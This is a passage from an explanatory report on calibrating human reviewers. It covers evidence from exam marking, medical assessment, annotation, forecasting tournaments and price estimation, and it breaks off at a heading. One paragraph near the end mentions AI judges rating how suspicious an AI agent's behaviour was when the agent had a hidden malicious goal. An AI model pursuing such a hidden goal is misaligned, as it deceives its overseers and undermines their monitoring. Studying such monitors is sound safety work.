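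The descriptions came word for word from the NIH's definitions of the scores, which also supplied the correct answers. Professors who had seen the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not. The ICC was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.99) with the video and 0.61 (0.32 to 0.96) without it. These estimates are imprecise because there were only four descriptions.

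Random assignment makes it likely that the video caused the improvement, but the improvement was in knowledge of a scale, just after a lesson on it. Nobody read an actual proposal, and two professors who know exactly what a 4 means can still disagree about whether a weakness is minor. Sattler and colleagues say their results probably reflect a best case, and mention earlier studies of full proposals in which reliability was between 0.2 and 0.4.

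The trial shows that organisations shouldn't assume experienced reviewers know the scale. The experienced professors had served on an average of 19 review panels and felt more familiar with the scale than the novices did, but they were no better at choosing the right score.

Reviewers who judge performances have benefited less. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of training for doctors who assess trainees. Four of the studies found a benefit. Only seven measured agreement between raters; others measured accuracy or the quality of written assessments.

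None of the four studies of technical skills found an effect. In one, eight surgeons used a checklist to score a video of someone tying a surgical knot. Their reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.80 in the untrained group and 0.71 in the trained group. This is weak evidence against calibration because the untrained surgeons already agreed well, which left little room for improvement, and the training taught surgeons to avoid common rating errors instead of giving them a shared standard.

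In a larger trial of frame-of-reference training, which does teach a shared standard, 47 surgeons were randomly assigned to watch a training video or not, then scored ten trainees on suturing and knot tying. The trained surgeons agreed slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the review's three authors also worked on this trial. According to Lee and colleagues, the effect was again judged by whether confidence intervals overlapped, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

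Vergis and colleagues rate most of the 14 studies as poor to moderate in quality, and only two included a sample-size calculation. The null results rule out a large, dependable effect of short training on surgeons' ratings, but not a small one.

### More consistent, but still harsh or lenient

An average agreement figure can hide what training changed. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 essay markers, half of them experienced, for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. They marked overlapping sets of essays before and after training, so a statistical model could separate each marker's severity from their consistency.

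Before training, the inexperienced markers were harsher and more erratic than the others. Training narrowed that gap and made most markers more consistent in their own scoring, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making a marker's scores predictable than at making different markers' scores identical. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

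Other studies have also found that differences in severity persist after training. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking describes a study of judges who scored tissue slides after a three-hour training session. The judges still differed significantly in severity, and the researchers concluded that people cannot be "trained, cajoled or coerced" into equal strictness. In Lee and colleagues' study, training reduced the differences in how severely clinicians rated patients on average, but those who had been harsher in the first round generally remained so in the second.

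After such training, a report could still pass with a lenient analyst and fail with a harsh one if the firm uses a fixed cut-off. But predictable harshness is easier to handle than erratic marking. Sykes, Novaković and colleagues (2009), in *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, explain that English exam boards can "scale" a consistently severe examiner's scores by adding marks, which preserves the examiner's rank order. Scaling would do little for an examiner whose severity changes from day to day.

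### How long does it last?

Scaling depends on harsh examiners staying equally harsh. Meadows and Billington found contradictory evidence on whether they do.

| What people judged | Period | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| School exams in English, geography and theatre studies | One marking period | No evidence of change |
| A-level English | One marking period | Only minor changes |
| Exams with the same judges over many sessions | Ten years | Most judges kept their own level, despite retraining |
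| Writing, 16 examiners | Seven days | Ten examiners shifted significantly between the first and last day |
| Students' dramatic performances | One month | Experts, enthusiasts and novices all changed |
| Spoken English | 20 months | Significant changes |

In the seven-day study, examiners re-marked scripts from the first day at the end of the period, so differences between scripts can't explain the shifts. But the review doesn't give their size, and even statistically significant shifts may be too small to matter. Experience may also explain some of the conflict, since in the study of dramatic performances the novices' severity changed nearly four times as much as the experts'.

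Senior examiners' impressions are a poor guide to drift. Examiners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland mark for two to three weeks after their standardisation meeting. *Marking consistency over time*, by Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, reports a belief among senior staff that accuracy declines as the deadline approaches. It also points out that supervisors under pressure concentrate their late checks on the examiners who worry them most. Marking would therefore appear to get worse even if nobody's standard had changed. The study itself found minor changes in A-level English marking.

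Raters' severity can stay stable even if training had no lasting effect. The judges in the ten-year study kept their personal levels of leniency through repeated retraining, which suggests that retraining did little to change them. Eckes likewise cites research on groups of raters whose differences in severity persisted for three years.

Researchers can tell whether the benefit lasts only by comparing trained and untrained reviewers again later. Vergis and colleagues describe two studies that did this. In one, the surgeons repeated their suturing and knot-tying assessments after two weeks, and training still made no significant difference. The other randomly assigned hospital doctors to a four-day workshop on assessing how trainees deal with patients. The trained doctors agreed more on scripted videos, and the improvement remained eight months later. Vergis and colleagues consider this the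 only high-quality study of the 14. Its workshop was far longer than an 11-minute video or a single meeting, so the result may not apply to brief sessions.

Lee and colleagues checked whether their clinicians had gone back to their old way of scoring after the training. On all five scales, clinicians who waited longer between the training and their second ratings tended to score more as they had before. The trend wasn't statistically significant, but with six clinicians, only a very strong trend would have been.

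Even trained readers may have trouble repeating their own scores. In a Californian study that Meadows and Billington cite, readers marked the same two essays a year apart on a six-point scale. Only 20% of the scores were the same both times, while two rolls of a die would match 17% of the time. The pass mark was 4, so a one-point difference could decide whether an essay passed. Two essays are far too few for a general estimate.

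Agreement can also collapse when the team changes, as it did when a new annotator joined Baes and colleagues' study of mental health stigma. The guidelines apparently left out some of what the original three annotators had learned from their discussions.

Finally, reviewers can drift together. If all three of the firm's analysts gradually become five points more generous, they will still agree as much as before, and the firm will notice the change only if it compares their scores with fixed reference marks.

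## Do calibrated reviewers come closer to expert marks?

In psychology experiments, training has generally brought reviewers' scores closer to those of experts, but the gains in exam marking and medicine have been smaller and less consistent. In all these studies, a reviewer counts as accurate if their scores match the experts', even if the experts were wrong.

### How much does training help?

The best evidence for training comes from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Both cover frame-of-reference training, which teaches a common standard through practice cases. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found that it improved accuracy more than three other kinds of training did, with an effect size of 0.83. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found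 a smaller effect, 0.50.

The effect size, $d$, expresses the difference between trained and untrained reviewers in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{a}_{\text{untrained}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is a group's average accuracy and $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy among reviewers in the same group. If accuracy follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a $d$ of 0.83 means that the average trained reviewer is more accurate than 80% of untrained ones. With a $d$ of 0.50, the figure is 69%. But even then, an untrained reviewer picked at random would be more accurate than a randomly picked trained one 36% of the time.

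An effect size also doesn't show how many points of error the training removes. Suppose untrained analysts miss the panel's score for a market report by 8 points on average, and the standard deviation between analysts is 2 points. Training with a $d$ of 0.50 would reduce the average miss to 7 points. The firm would have to decide whether that 1-point improvement is worth an afternoon of everyone's time.

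Roch and colleagues also found that training improved two kinds of accuracy the most. One was behavioural accuracy, which is how correctly reviewers observe and remember what the person did. The other was "differential accuracy" as the psychologist Walter Borman defined it, which is based on the correlation between a reviewer's scores and the target scores and so ignores constant harshness or leniency. Trained reviewers therefore got much better at telling good performances from bad ones, which is compatible with Cushing Weigle's finding that reviewers still differ in severity after training.

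Experts set the target scores in this kind of research, but their expertise varies. Several experiments used the same two videos of managers, for which the experts were three graduate students with an average of three years' experience as assessors. They scored the videos separately and then met to agree on final scores. The trainees were undergraduates, most of whom had never rated anyone's performance. Beginners have more to learn than professional reviewers, so a firm shouldn't expect the same gain from experienced analysts.

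### Practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines explanation, practice and feedback. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated their effects in *Rater training*, using a more carefully designed control group than earlier studies had. Practice improved accuracy even without feedback, and feedback on that practice improved it further. Explanation made raters agree more with one another but no more accurate than the control group.

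This is direct evidence that reviewers can agree more without becoming more accurate. It also suggests that, in studies without a control group, improvement attributed to a lesson may have happened with practice alone.

The testing organisation ETS got a similar result for feedback in two experiments with newly trained raters. In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (2020), some raters received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, and others received none. The feedback was either a written explanation of the correct score or a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback made raters more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation.

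These results suggest that a firm with limited time would gain more from having analysts score many practice reports, and see the correct score after each one, than from longer presentations about the rubric.

### An experiment with and without a meeting

Bringing examiners together is expensive, so exam boards have a practical reason to ask whether training needs a meeting. In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2009) recruited 24 psychology examiners, half of whom had marked other A-level psychology exams and half of whom had never marked an exam. Within each half, they randomly assigned six to attend a standardisation meeting and six to train remotely.

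All the examiners first marked a large batch of answers using only the questions and mark schemes. They then read guidance, marked five answers to each question, and opened a sealed envelope containing a team leader's marks and reasons. They marked five more answers to each question, which the remote examiners checked against a second envelope and the others discussed with the team leaders in Cambridge. Everyone then marked ten further answers to each question, discussed them with the team leaders by phone, and marked a second large batch.

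The training covered only half of the questions. The other half were very similar, so they showed whether examiners could apply what they had learned to questions outside the training. Two team leaders, one for short answers and one for essays, set the reference marks. The table shows how far examiners' marks were from the reference marks on average, in either direction. The figures for the second batch are adjusted for differences in the first.

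| Question | Before training | After, with meeting | After, remote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two marks, covered in training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Two marks, not covered | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Four marks, covered | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Four marks, not covered | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Twelve-mark essays, covered | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Twelve-mark essays, not covered | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.35 |

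Examiners' essay marks moved about a quarter closer to the team leader's on the questions covered in training, and slightly more on the others. Raikes and colleagues conclude that the examiners had learned something they could apply to other questions. That is plausible, but every examiner received some form of training, so the experiment can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone.

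The meeting itself made little difference. On the two-mark questions covered in training, it brought examiners closer by 0.04 marks per answer. On the essays covered in training, new examiners were closer to the team leader after remote training (1.51 marks away) than after the meeting (1.81), while experienced examiners were slightly closer after the meeting (1.46 against 1.59). On the essays not covered, the remote examiners did better regardless of experience.

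Even these small differences are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The analysis treats 4,600 marks on the two-mark questions as independent observations, but they came from only 23 examiners (one examiner's marks seem to be missing). An examiner who misunderstands a mark scheme will probably make the same mistake on many answers, so 200 marks from one person provide much less information than single marks from 200 people. The results give no good reason to prefer either format, but remote training costs less.

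Accuracy got worse on the four-mark question covered in training. New examiners who attended the meeting did worst, differing from the team leader by 0.86 marks. Raikes and colleagues call the question anomalous but don't explain the result. The second batch may have been harder to mark, although the researchers had matched the batches by the marks that students originally received. Or the team leader may have explained one interpretation of the mark scheme and then applied another. Because the reference marks came from one person, nobody can tell whether the examiners or the team leader marked incorrectly.

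That team leader had also trained the examiners. Raikes and colleagues acknowledge that each reference mark came from one person, who may not have been typical, though both team leaders had done the job successfully in the real exams. The experiment therefore shows that examiners can learn to mark more like the person who trains them. The results would have been more informative if another team leader, who took no part in the training, had marked the same answers.

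### Experienced examiners have less to gain

Earlier British experiments with experienced examiners found even less benefit. The exam board AQA summarises two by Baird, Greatorex and Bell, published in 2004 as *What makes marking reliable?*. In the first, all the examiners got a mark scheme, and some also got example scripts with feedback on how they had marked them. In the second, everyone got the mark scheme and the examples, but only some attended a meeting to discuss them. Neither the examples nor the meeting made marking more reliable.

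Raikes and colleagues describe two kinds of meeting among experienced GCSE history examiners. In some, the examiners agreed on the standard together, and in others the principal examiner tried to impose it. Neither kind helped, so the choice between them may matter less than the arguments over ownership and authority suggest.

These examiners already knew the subject, the exam and probably many earlier mark schemes. Raikes and colleagues also describe a 2007 study that compared experienced maths and physics examiners with graduates in those subjects who had never taught or examined. After a standardisation meeting, the graduates' accuracy improved much more than the examiners' on questions that required complex marking strategies. However, the graduates might have gained as much from another kind of training.

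A firm could use this to decide whom to train. If it measures its analysts against reference marks first, it can concentrate on new analysts and anyone who is often far off, since an analyst who already matches the panel on nearly every report can't improve much.

### Stricter doctors

Medical schools also train examiners for clinical exams, in which an examiner watches a student examine a patient or carry out another practical task. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, found 20 studies of this training. Some reported modest improvements in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or harsher marking.

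One study in the review, by Weitz and colleagues in 2014, compared how trained and untrained doctors scored videos of medical students performing a physical examination. The trained doctors had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored and discussed four videos. An expert panel set the target scores. The trained doctors gave lower scores than the untrained ones, but their scores were no closer to the panel's.

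Reviewers can change their standard without becoming more or less accurate. Suppose untrained analysts score reports 5 points above the panel on average, and trained analysts score them 5 points below. Training has shifted the scores by 10 points, but the average error is still 5. The review doesn't report whether this happened to Weitz's doctors, but the example shows why a firm shouldn't assume that stricter marking is more accurate.

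Other studies found the same increase in strictness. In one from 2008, examiners who had taken a half-day course gave lower marks and fewer passes than those who had not, but nobody compared their marks with a benchmark. After another, three-day programme, raters often scored performances as average when the actors had intended them to be excellent. Thampy and colleagues point out that increased strictness may mean that examiners have moved closer to the experts' standard or that they are suppressing their own legitimate judgments.

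The largest trial in the review took place at 12 medical schools with 171 assessors. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, reading the expert scores and reasons, and discussing them. Both groups then scored two new performances by actors, one borderline and one good. Training did not improve overall accuracy. (The review calls the main result accuracy in its table but variability between examiners in its text.) Training made scores for the borderline performance more accurate, and assessors whose scores were far from the others' moved closer to them.

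Thampy and colleagues suggest that calibration may help most with borderline cases, where a small error can change a pass into a fail. The idea deserves a further trial, but its main support is a secondary result from a study whose overall result was negative. The training also included a borderline example of the same task, which may have made the borderline test performance unusually easy to recognise.

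The clearest success in the review was a study of 36 physiotherapists, who all scored three videos of a physical examination. One group then discussed the videos in two 90-minute online sessions, while the control group only had the rubric explained to them. On later videos of the same examination, the discussion group was more accurate than the control group, both immediately afterwards and a month later. Raters who had been accurate from the start did not benefit, which fits the results for experienced exam markers.

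Vergis and colleagues' review of training for doctors contains another mixed pair of results. In one experiment, doctors who had an hour of training were more accurate than untrained doctors at assessing recorded consultations with a checklist. In the other, researchers randomly assigned surgeons to a long or a short course on rating trainees in the operating theatre, then compared their ratings with scores that experts had agreed on. Surgeons who took the long course matched the experts 88% of the time and those who took the short course 80%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

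That trial doesn't show that the extra training was useless. An increase from 80% to 88% would eliminate two-fifths of the mismatches, which most organisations would welcome. Only ten of the 44 surgeons were in the smaller group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. (Vergis and colleagues call these ten the "non-training group", although they also describe the trial as a comparison of two courses.)

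Reviewers may also reject the experts' standard after learning it. Thampy and colleagues describe interviews with 16 examiners who had watched a recorded performance and compared their own score with the panel's. Some changed their standard, but others dismissed the panel's score, particularly when they found the reasons for it unconvincing. Examiners who knew the panel's score before watching paid less attention to the performance, so a firm's analysts should score each practice report before they see the reference mark.

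### Seven reviewers and three experts

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* is one of the few studies of AI outputs that measure reviewers against experts before and after calibration. Its reviewers, seven graduate students in clinical psychology, judged chatbot replies to people seeking mental health support. They recorded, for example, whether a reply told the user what to do and whether it showed accurate empathy. Three clinical experts, who had written the rubric, agreed on reference labels for the same replies. The table shows how often each reviewer matched those labels before and after the calibration workshop.

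| Reviewer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* reports an average gain of 4.6 points as confirmation that calibration worked. This average excludes reviewer 7, whom the researchers dropped from the project for poor agreement with the experts. Dropping that reviewer from the main work was reasonable, but an estimate of the workshop's effect should include everyone who attended. With all seven reviewers, the average gain is 3.8 points.

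According to an appendix, the two rounds used different sets of conversational turns, though the main description of the method can read as if reviewers coded the same ten turns twice. Each turn has 80 items to label, and each reviewer labelled about 400 items per round, which supports the appendix because it works out to five turns per round. If the sets did differ, the gain can't come from reviewers remembering the answers they had discussed, but it could come from the second set being easier.

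Most of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance. Even if all 400 items were independent, a reviewer's match rate would have to change by about 6 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Items from the same conversation are related, so the change would have to be larger than that. The reviewers who started lowest tended to gain the most, which would also happen if some had been unlucky in the first round. No group skipped the workshop, so we can't separate its effect from this one.

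The match rates are also somewhat generous because, on six of the 20 attributes, the researchers counted certain neighbouring scores as the same. In the second round, this rule raised the average agreement between pairs of retained reviewers from 69.3% to 75.6%. The rule applied in both rounds, so it doesn't explain the improvement, but a reviewer with an 80% match rate gave scores identical to the experts' less than 80% of the time.

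Together, the results are consistent with a modest benefit from the workshop. But the reviewers moved towards the opinion of the three people who wrote the rubric and the training materials. Clinical psychologists from another tradition might have labelled the replies differently, and nobody followed the users to see which replies helped them.

### When the answer key follows an older rule

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* shows how badly reviewers can appear to perform when the reference marks are out of date. Its coders read pairs of Chinese government directives and decided whether both concerned the same policy. If so, they also decided whether the later directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed it.

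Two expert coders separately labelled 119 pairs and agreed on 88.2% of the related-or-unrelated decisions. Yet each matched the original gold labels only about 43% to 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The coders had read the directives correctly, but they were following a different rule from the people who made the gold labels. Those people had followed an early instruction to mark a pair as unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different. The researchers tightened the rule before the two coders started, so that a pair counted as related only if both directives belonged to the same programme or set of regulations. One example in the codebook pairs Jilin City's 1993 gas regulations with Benxi City's from 2013. The subject is the same, but each city was regulating its own gas supply, so the pair is unrelated under the new rule.

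The two newly trained coders had the same problem. Their test had 30 pairs, many of them borderline. When deciding whether each pair was related, they agreed with each other 83% of the time but matched the gold labels only 50% and 53% of the time. When they also had to say what the later directive did, they agreed with each other on 67% of pairs and with the gold labels on 17% and 13%. None of the pairs had a gold label of "unrelated", so every "unrelated" verdict counted as a mistake. Both coders had learned the rule well enough to apply it similarly, but a manager who saw only their match with the gold labels would conclude that the training had failed.

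The researchers later checked 158 pairs in which the directives came, or might have come, from different jurisdictions, and changed 60 gold labels to "unrelated". Three of the relabeled pairs were in the 30-pair test. Both new coders had already called all three unrelated, so their answers on these pairs were correct under the final rule even though they disagreed with the original answer key.

Outdated reference marks also distort comparisons between AI systems. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* tested GPT-5 and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original gold labels. Against those labels, the smaller model had a kappa of 0.524 and GPT-5 had 0.256. One coder then relabelled a smaller set of difficult pairs under the stricter rule, and against these labels the smaller model had a kappa of 0.113 and GPT-5 had 0.255. The two sets contain different mixtures of pairs, and one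 coder's labels aren't definitive, but a firm choosing between the models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which labels it used.

Whenever an organisation changes its rubric, it should therefore check its reference marks before it uses them to test anyone.

### Reference marks made by consensus

Organisations often try to make reference marks more trustworthy by asking several experts to agree on them. This helps if the experts first judge each case separately. Suppose each expert's scores vary randomly around the panel's shared standard with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of three separate scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points (6 divided by the square root of 3). But if all three experts are 5 points too generous, their average will be too.

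Settling a score by discussion isn't guaranteed to reduce noise. The panel may adopt the view of its most senior or confident member, in which case three experts provide little more information than one. Discussion can also correct mistakes, such as when one expert has noticed a false citation that the others missed. The final score doesn't show which happened or how far apart the experts were at the start, so a case that split them evenly looks as certain as one on which they agreed immediately. A panel should keep its members' original scores alongside the agreed one.

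Studies of calibration have a further problem if the experts who set the reference marks also train the reviewers. Let $x$ be a reviewer's score, $r$ the reference mark and $t$ the correct score. The reviewer's measured error, $x-r$, is the difference between the reviewer's real error, $x-t$, and the panel's error, $r-t$. Squaring this and averaging over many cases gives

$$\overline{(x-r)^2} = \overline{(x-t)^2} + \overline{(r-t)^2} - 2\,\overline{(x-t)(r-t)}$$

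The last term is large when the reviewer and the panel tend to make the same mistakes. Training can increase it by teaching reviewers the panel's mistakes along with its good judgment, which lowers their measured error even if their real error doesn't fall.

The three analysts who gave a market report 52, 64 and 70 illustrate this. Suppose the correct score is 60, though nobody at the firm knows it. After training, one analyst scores the report one point below the panel, one gives the same score as the panel, and one scores it one point above. The table shows the analysts' mean squared error for three panels.

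| Panel's score | Error against panel, before | Error against panel, after | Real error, before | Real error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | 60 | 0.7 | 60 | 0.7 |
| 66 | 72 | 0.7 | 60 | 36.7 |
| 70 | 120 | 0.7 | 60 | 100.7 |

With the panel at 66, training still helps even though the panel is 6 points off, because the analysts were typically further from the correct score. With the panel at 70, training makes the analysts less accurate, yet their measured error falls more than in the other two cases.

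When reviewers' marks move closer to the experts' marks, this therefore shows that the reviewers have adopted more of the experts' standard. Their marks are more accurate only to the extent that this standard is right. The evidence for improved accuracy is strongest when the experts judged separately, agreed closely and took no part in the training, and when reviewers improved on new cases more than an untrained group did. None of the studies described here clearly meets all of these conditions.

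For some tasks, an organisation mainly wants its reviewers to adopt the experts' standard. An exam board needs its examiners to apply the mark scheme as the principal examiner interprets it, and a content policy means largely what the company's policy team decides it means. But if a market report forecasts next year's sales, the expert panel's opinion of the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

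## Does calibration help where the right answer is later known?

A market report's forecast of next year's sales can later be checked against actual sales, which don't depend on a panel's judgment. Known outcomes therefore give the cleanest test of calibration, because copying the panel brings reviewers closer to the right answer only if the panel was right.

Outcomes involve luck. A careful sales forecast can fail because of a strike nobody could have foreseen, so researchers need many cases and, ideally, a control group that judges the same ones.

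### What makes forecasters more accurate?

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments. Thousands of people in one team, the Good Judgment Project, estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used these forecasts to work out why some groups did better than others.

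Their BIN model divides accuracy into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest of that variation.

They illustrate this with a fair coin that a researcher tosses twice in each round. Forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 0.25 for anyone who knows nothing about the tosses. The last column of the table shows the average squared error, or Brier score, where lower is better.

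| Forecaster | Forecasts | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Knows the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.250 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 0.36 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

The second and third forecasters give the same mixture of forecasts, so only the outcomes show that one knows something useful and the other would do better to ignore the toss.

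If $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), the scores follow from

$$\overline{(p-y)^2} = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise} - \text{information}$$

Information is the covariance of $p$ and $y$, and noise is the variance of $p$ minus that covariance. Noise is already a variance here, so it isn't squared again. The forecaster who knows the first toss scores 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125.

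This simple version has a drawback, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Someone whose forecasts are all far too high has little room left to vary, so a large bias makes noise look small. Satopää and colleagues avoid this by working on a hidden scale without limits. An event happens if the total of all the relevant signals, $Z^*$, is above zero, and each forecaster has an impression $Z$ of that total:

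$$Z^* \sim N(\mu^*,\,1), \qquad Z \sim N(\mu^*+\mu,\ \gamma+\delta), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)=\gamma$$

Here $\mu$ is bias, $\gamma$ is information (from 0 for none to 1 for complete knowledge) and $\delta$ is noise. The forecaster then states the probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the scale into a probability.

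The last formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look just like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information. With that assumption, Satopää and colleagues could use Bayesian statistics to estimate the values of $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ that best fit the forecasts and outcomes. They needed many events because nobody can separate bias from noise in a forecast of a single event.

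### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events have happened. It also randomly assigned some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts online. The teams had 10 to 15 people, according to Satopää's slides, which are also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*. Each year the project selected the most accurate 2% of forecasters as "superforecasters", who could then work together.

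The table shows the estimates for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The comparisons use between 87 and 191 questions each.

| Change | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Training for teams | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
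| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.08 |

A positive bias means that forecasters overestimated the chance that the status quo would change, which happened in about 19% of cases. The tutorial was meant to reduce biases, but it hardly affected this one. By the model's estimate, the tutorial improved individuals' Brier scores by 7.0%, of which 6.2 percentage points came from lower noise.

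For trained forecasters, working in a team reduced the model's expected Brier score by about 18%. Of that, 8.1 percentage points came from less noise, 6.0 from less bias and 3.8 from better information. Actual scores fell by roughly a quarter, so the model doesn't account for the whole improvement.

Superforecasters had the least noise and the most information, but the project chose them for their accuracy, so their result isn't a treatment effect. In about the last ten days before an outcome, they also became more biased than ordinary teams, because their forecasts for unlikely events fell too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition caused this. A forecaster who rounds 5% down to almost nothing gains slightly whenever the event doesn't happen, which may tempt someone who wants to finish first. A firm that ranks its analysts by outcomes could create the same temptation.

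These results are encouraging for efforts to improve accuracy by reducing noise, but noise in the BIN model is not the same as disagreement. If every forecaster on a team believes the same false rumour, they agree perfectly, yet the rumour's effect still counts as noise, as does overconfidence. Two forecasters may also disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, and forcing them to agree could lose information.

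The three interventions also only partly resemble calibration sessions. The tutorial taught general reasoning without a shared rubric or a comparison of scores. Team members compared and discussed their judgments, but they could keep looking at one another's forecasts, so their scores don't show how well they would have judged alone afterwards. Selecting superforecasters only changes who does the judging.

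### Discussion of questions with factual answers

Other experiments comparing discussion with separate judgment on questions of fact have had mixed results. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, cite some studies in which social influence led people to follow the group and become less accurate, and others in which interaction improved their estimates.

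In the more successful design, people first make an estimate alone, such as the number of countries in the Southern Hemisphere, then discuss it in small groups and try to agree. The average of several groups' answers has been more accurate than the average of a large crowd's separate answers, and individuals' answers have also improved after the discussion.

This supports discussing a case before settling it, but it doesn't show that discussion helps people judge later cases better on their own.

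Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' own experiment, from September 2026, tested only AI models. Three small models from different companies answered separately, discussed each case and then answered again. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar, their agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their separate ones, and their individual answers also improved. Discussion also made them better at scoring how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was when the agent had a hidden malicious goal. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. These results may matter to people who use panels of AI judges, but they aren't evidence about human reviewers.

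### Five ways to review an estimate

Reviewers can also reconsider their judgments without meeting. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not property valuers. They first practised on ten other apartments and saw the actual price of each. After estimating all 30, they reviewed their estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways.

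One group went through its estimates again, one by one. A second group did the same but also saw the price predicted by a statistical model. The model was trained on the actual prices of other apartments and was off by about $143,000 on average.

The other three groups reviewed 15 pairs of apartments. One group saw random pairs. For the remaining two, an algorithm looked for pairs that the participant had earlier priced in the opposite order from most people. Participants in only one of these two groups learned that their order conflicted with the majority's.

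To build this algorithm, the researchers had 800 other people compare pairs of apartments. They gave it no real prices, but its predictions of which apartment most people would consider more expensive matched the true price order 88.5% of the time.

| Method of review | Estimates changed | Average error fell by | Average distance from the group's mean fell by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
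| One by one, with the predicted price | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 (it rose) |
| Pairs that conflicted with the majority | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| The same kind of pairs, with the conflict explained | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

The predicted price reduced the average error by $97,300 more than one-by-one review did (95% confidence interval about $85,500 to $109,100). Choosing conflicting pairs reduced it by $25,600 more than one-by-one review ($13,700 to $37,500), or $20,500 more when participants also learned about the conflict. Consistency improved by $119,900, $24,200 and $24,000 more, respectively. Random pairs were no better than one-by-one review, and neither produced a clear improvement.

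Everyone saw the same predicted price, so following it was bound to make people more consistent. The paired reviews are more relevant to calibration. They suggest that it matters which cases people look at again, which supports the advice to start a session with the cases that reviewers disagree about. Telling participants about the conflict made no detectable difference, so a moderator might be able to show reviewers a suspicious pair without pressing the majority's view on them.

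Agreement and accuracy rose together here partly because the majority was usually right about which apartment cost more. The result doesn't show what would happen on a task where most people make the same mistake.

The experiment's large effects may also overstate how much participants learned. Participants revised old estimates with help, and nobody tested them on new apartments without it. Professional valuers might have gained less, as experienced examiners did from training. The "actual" price was the seller's listing price, not necessarily what a buyer paid.

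### Doctors who learn the diagnosis

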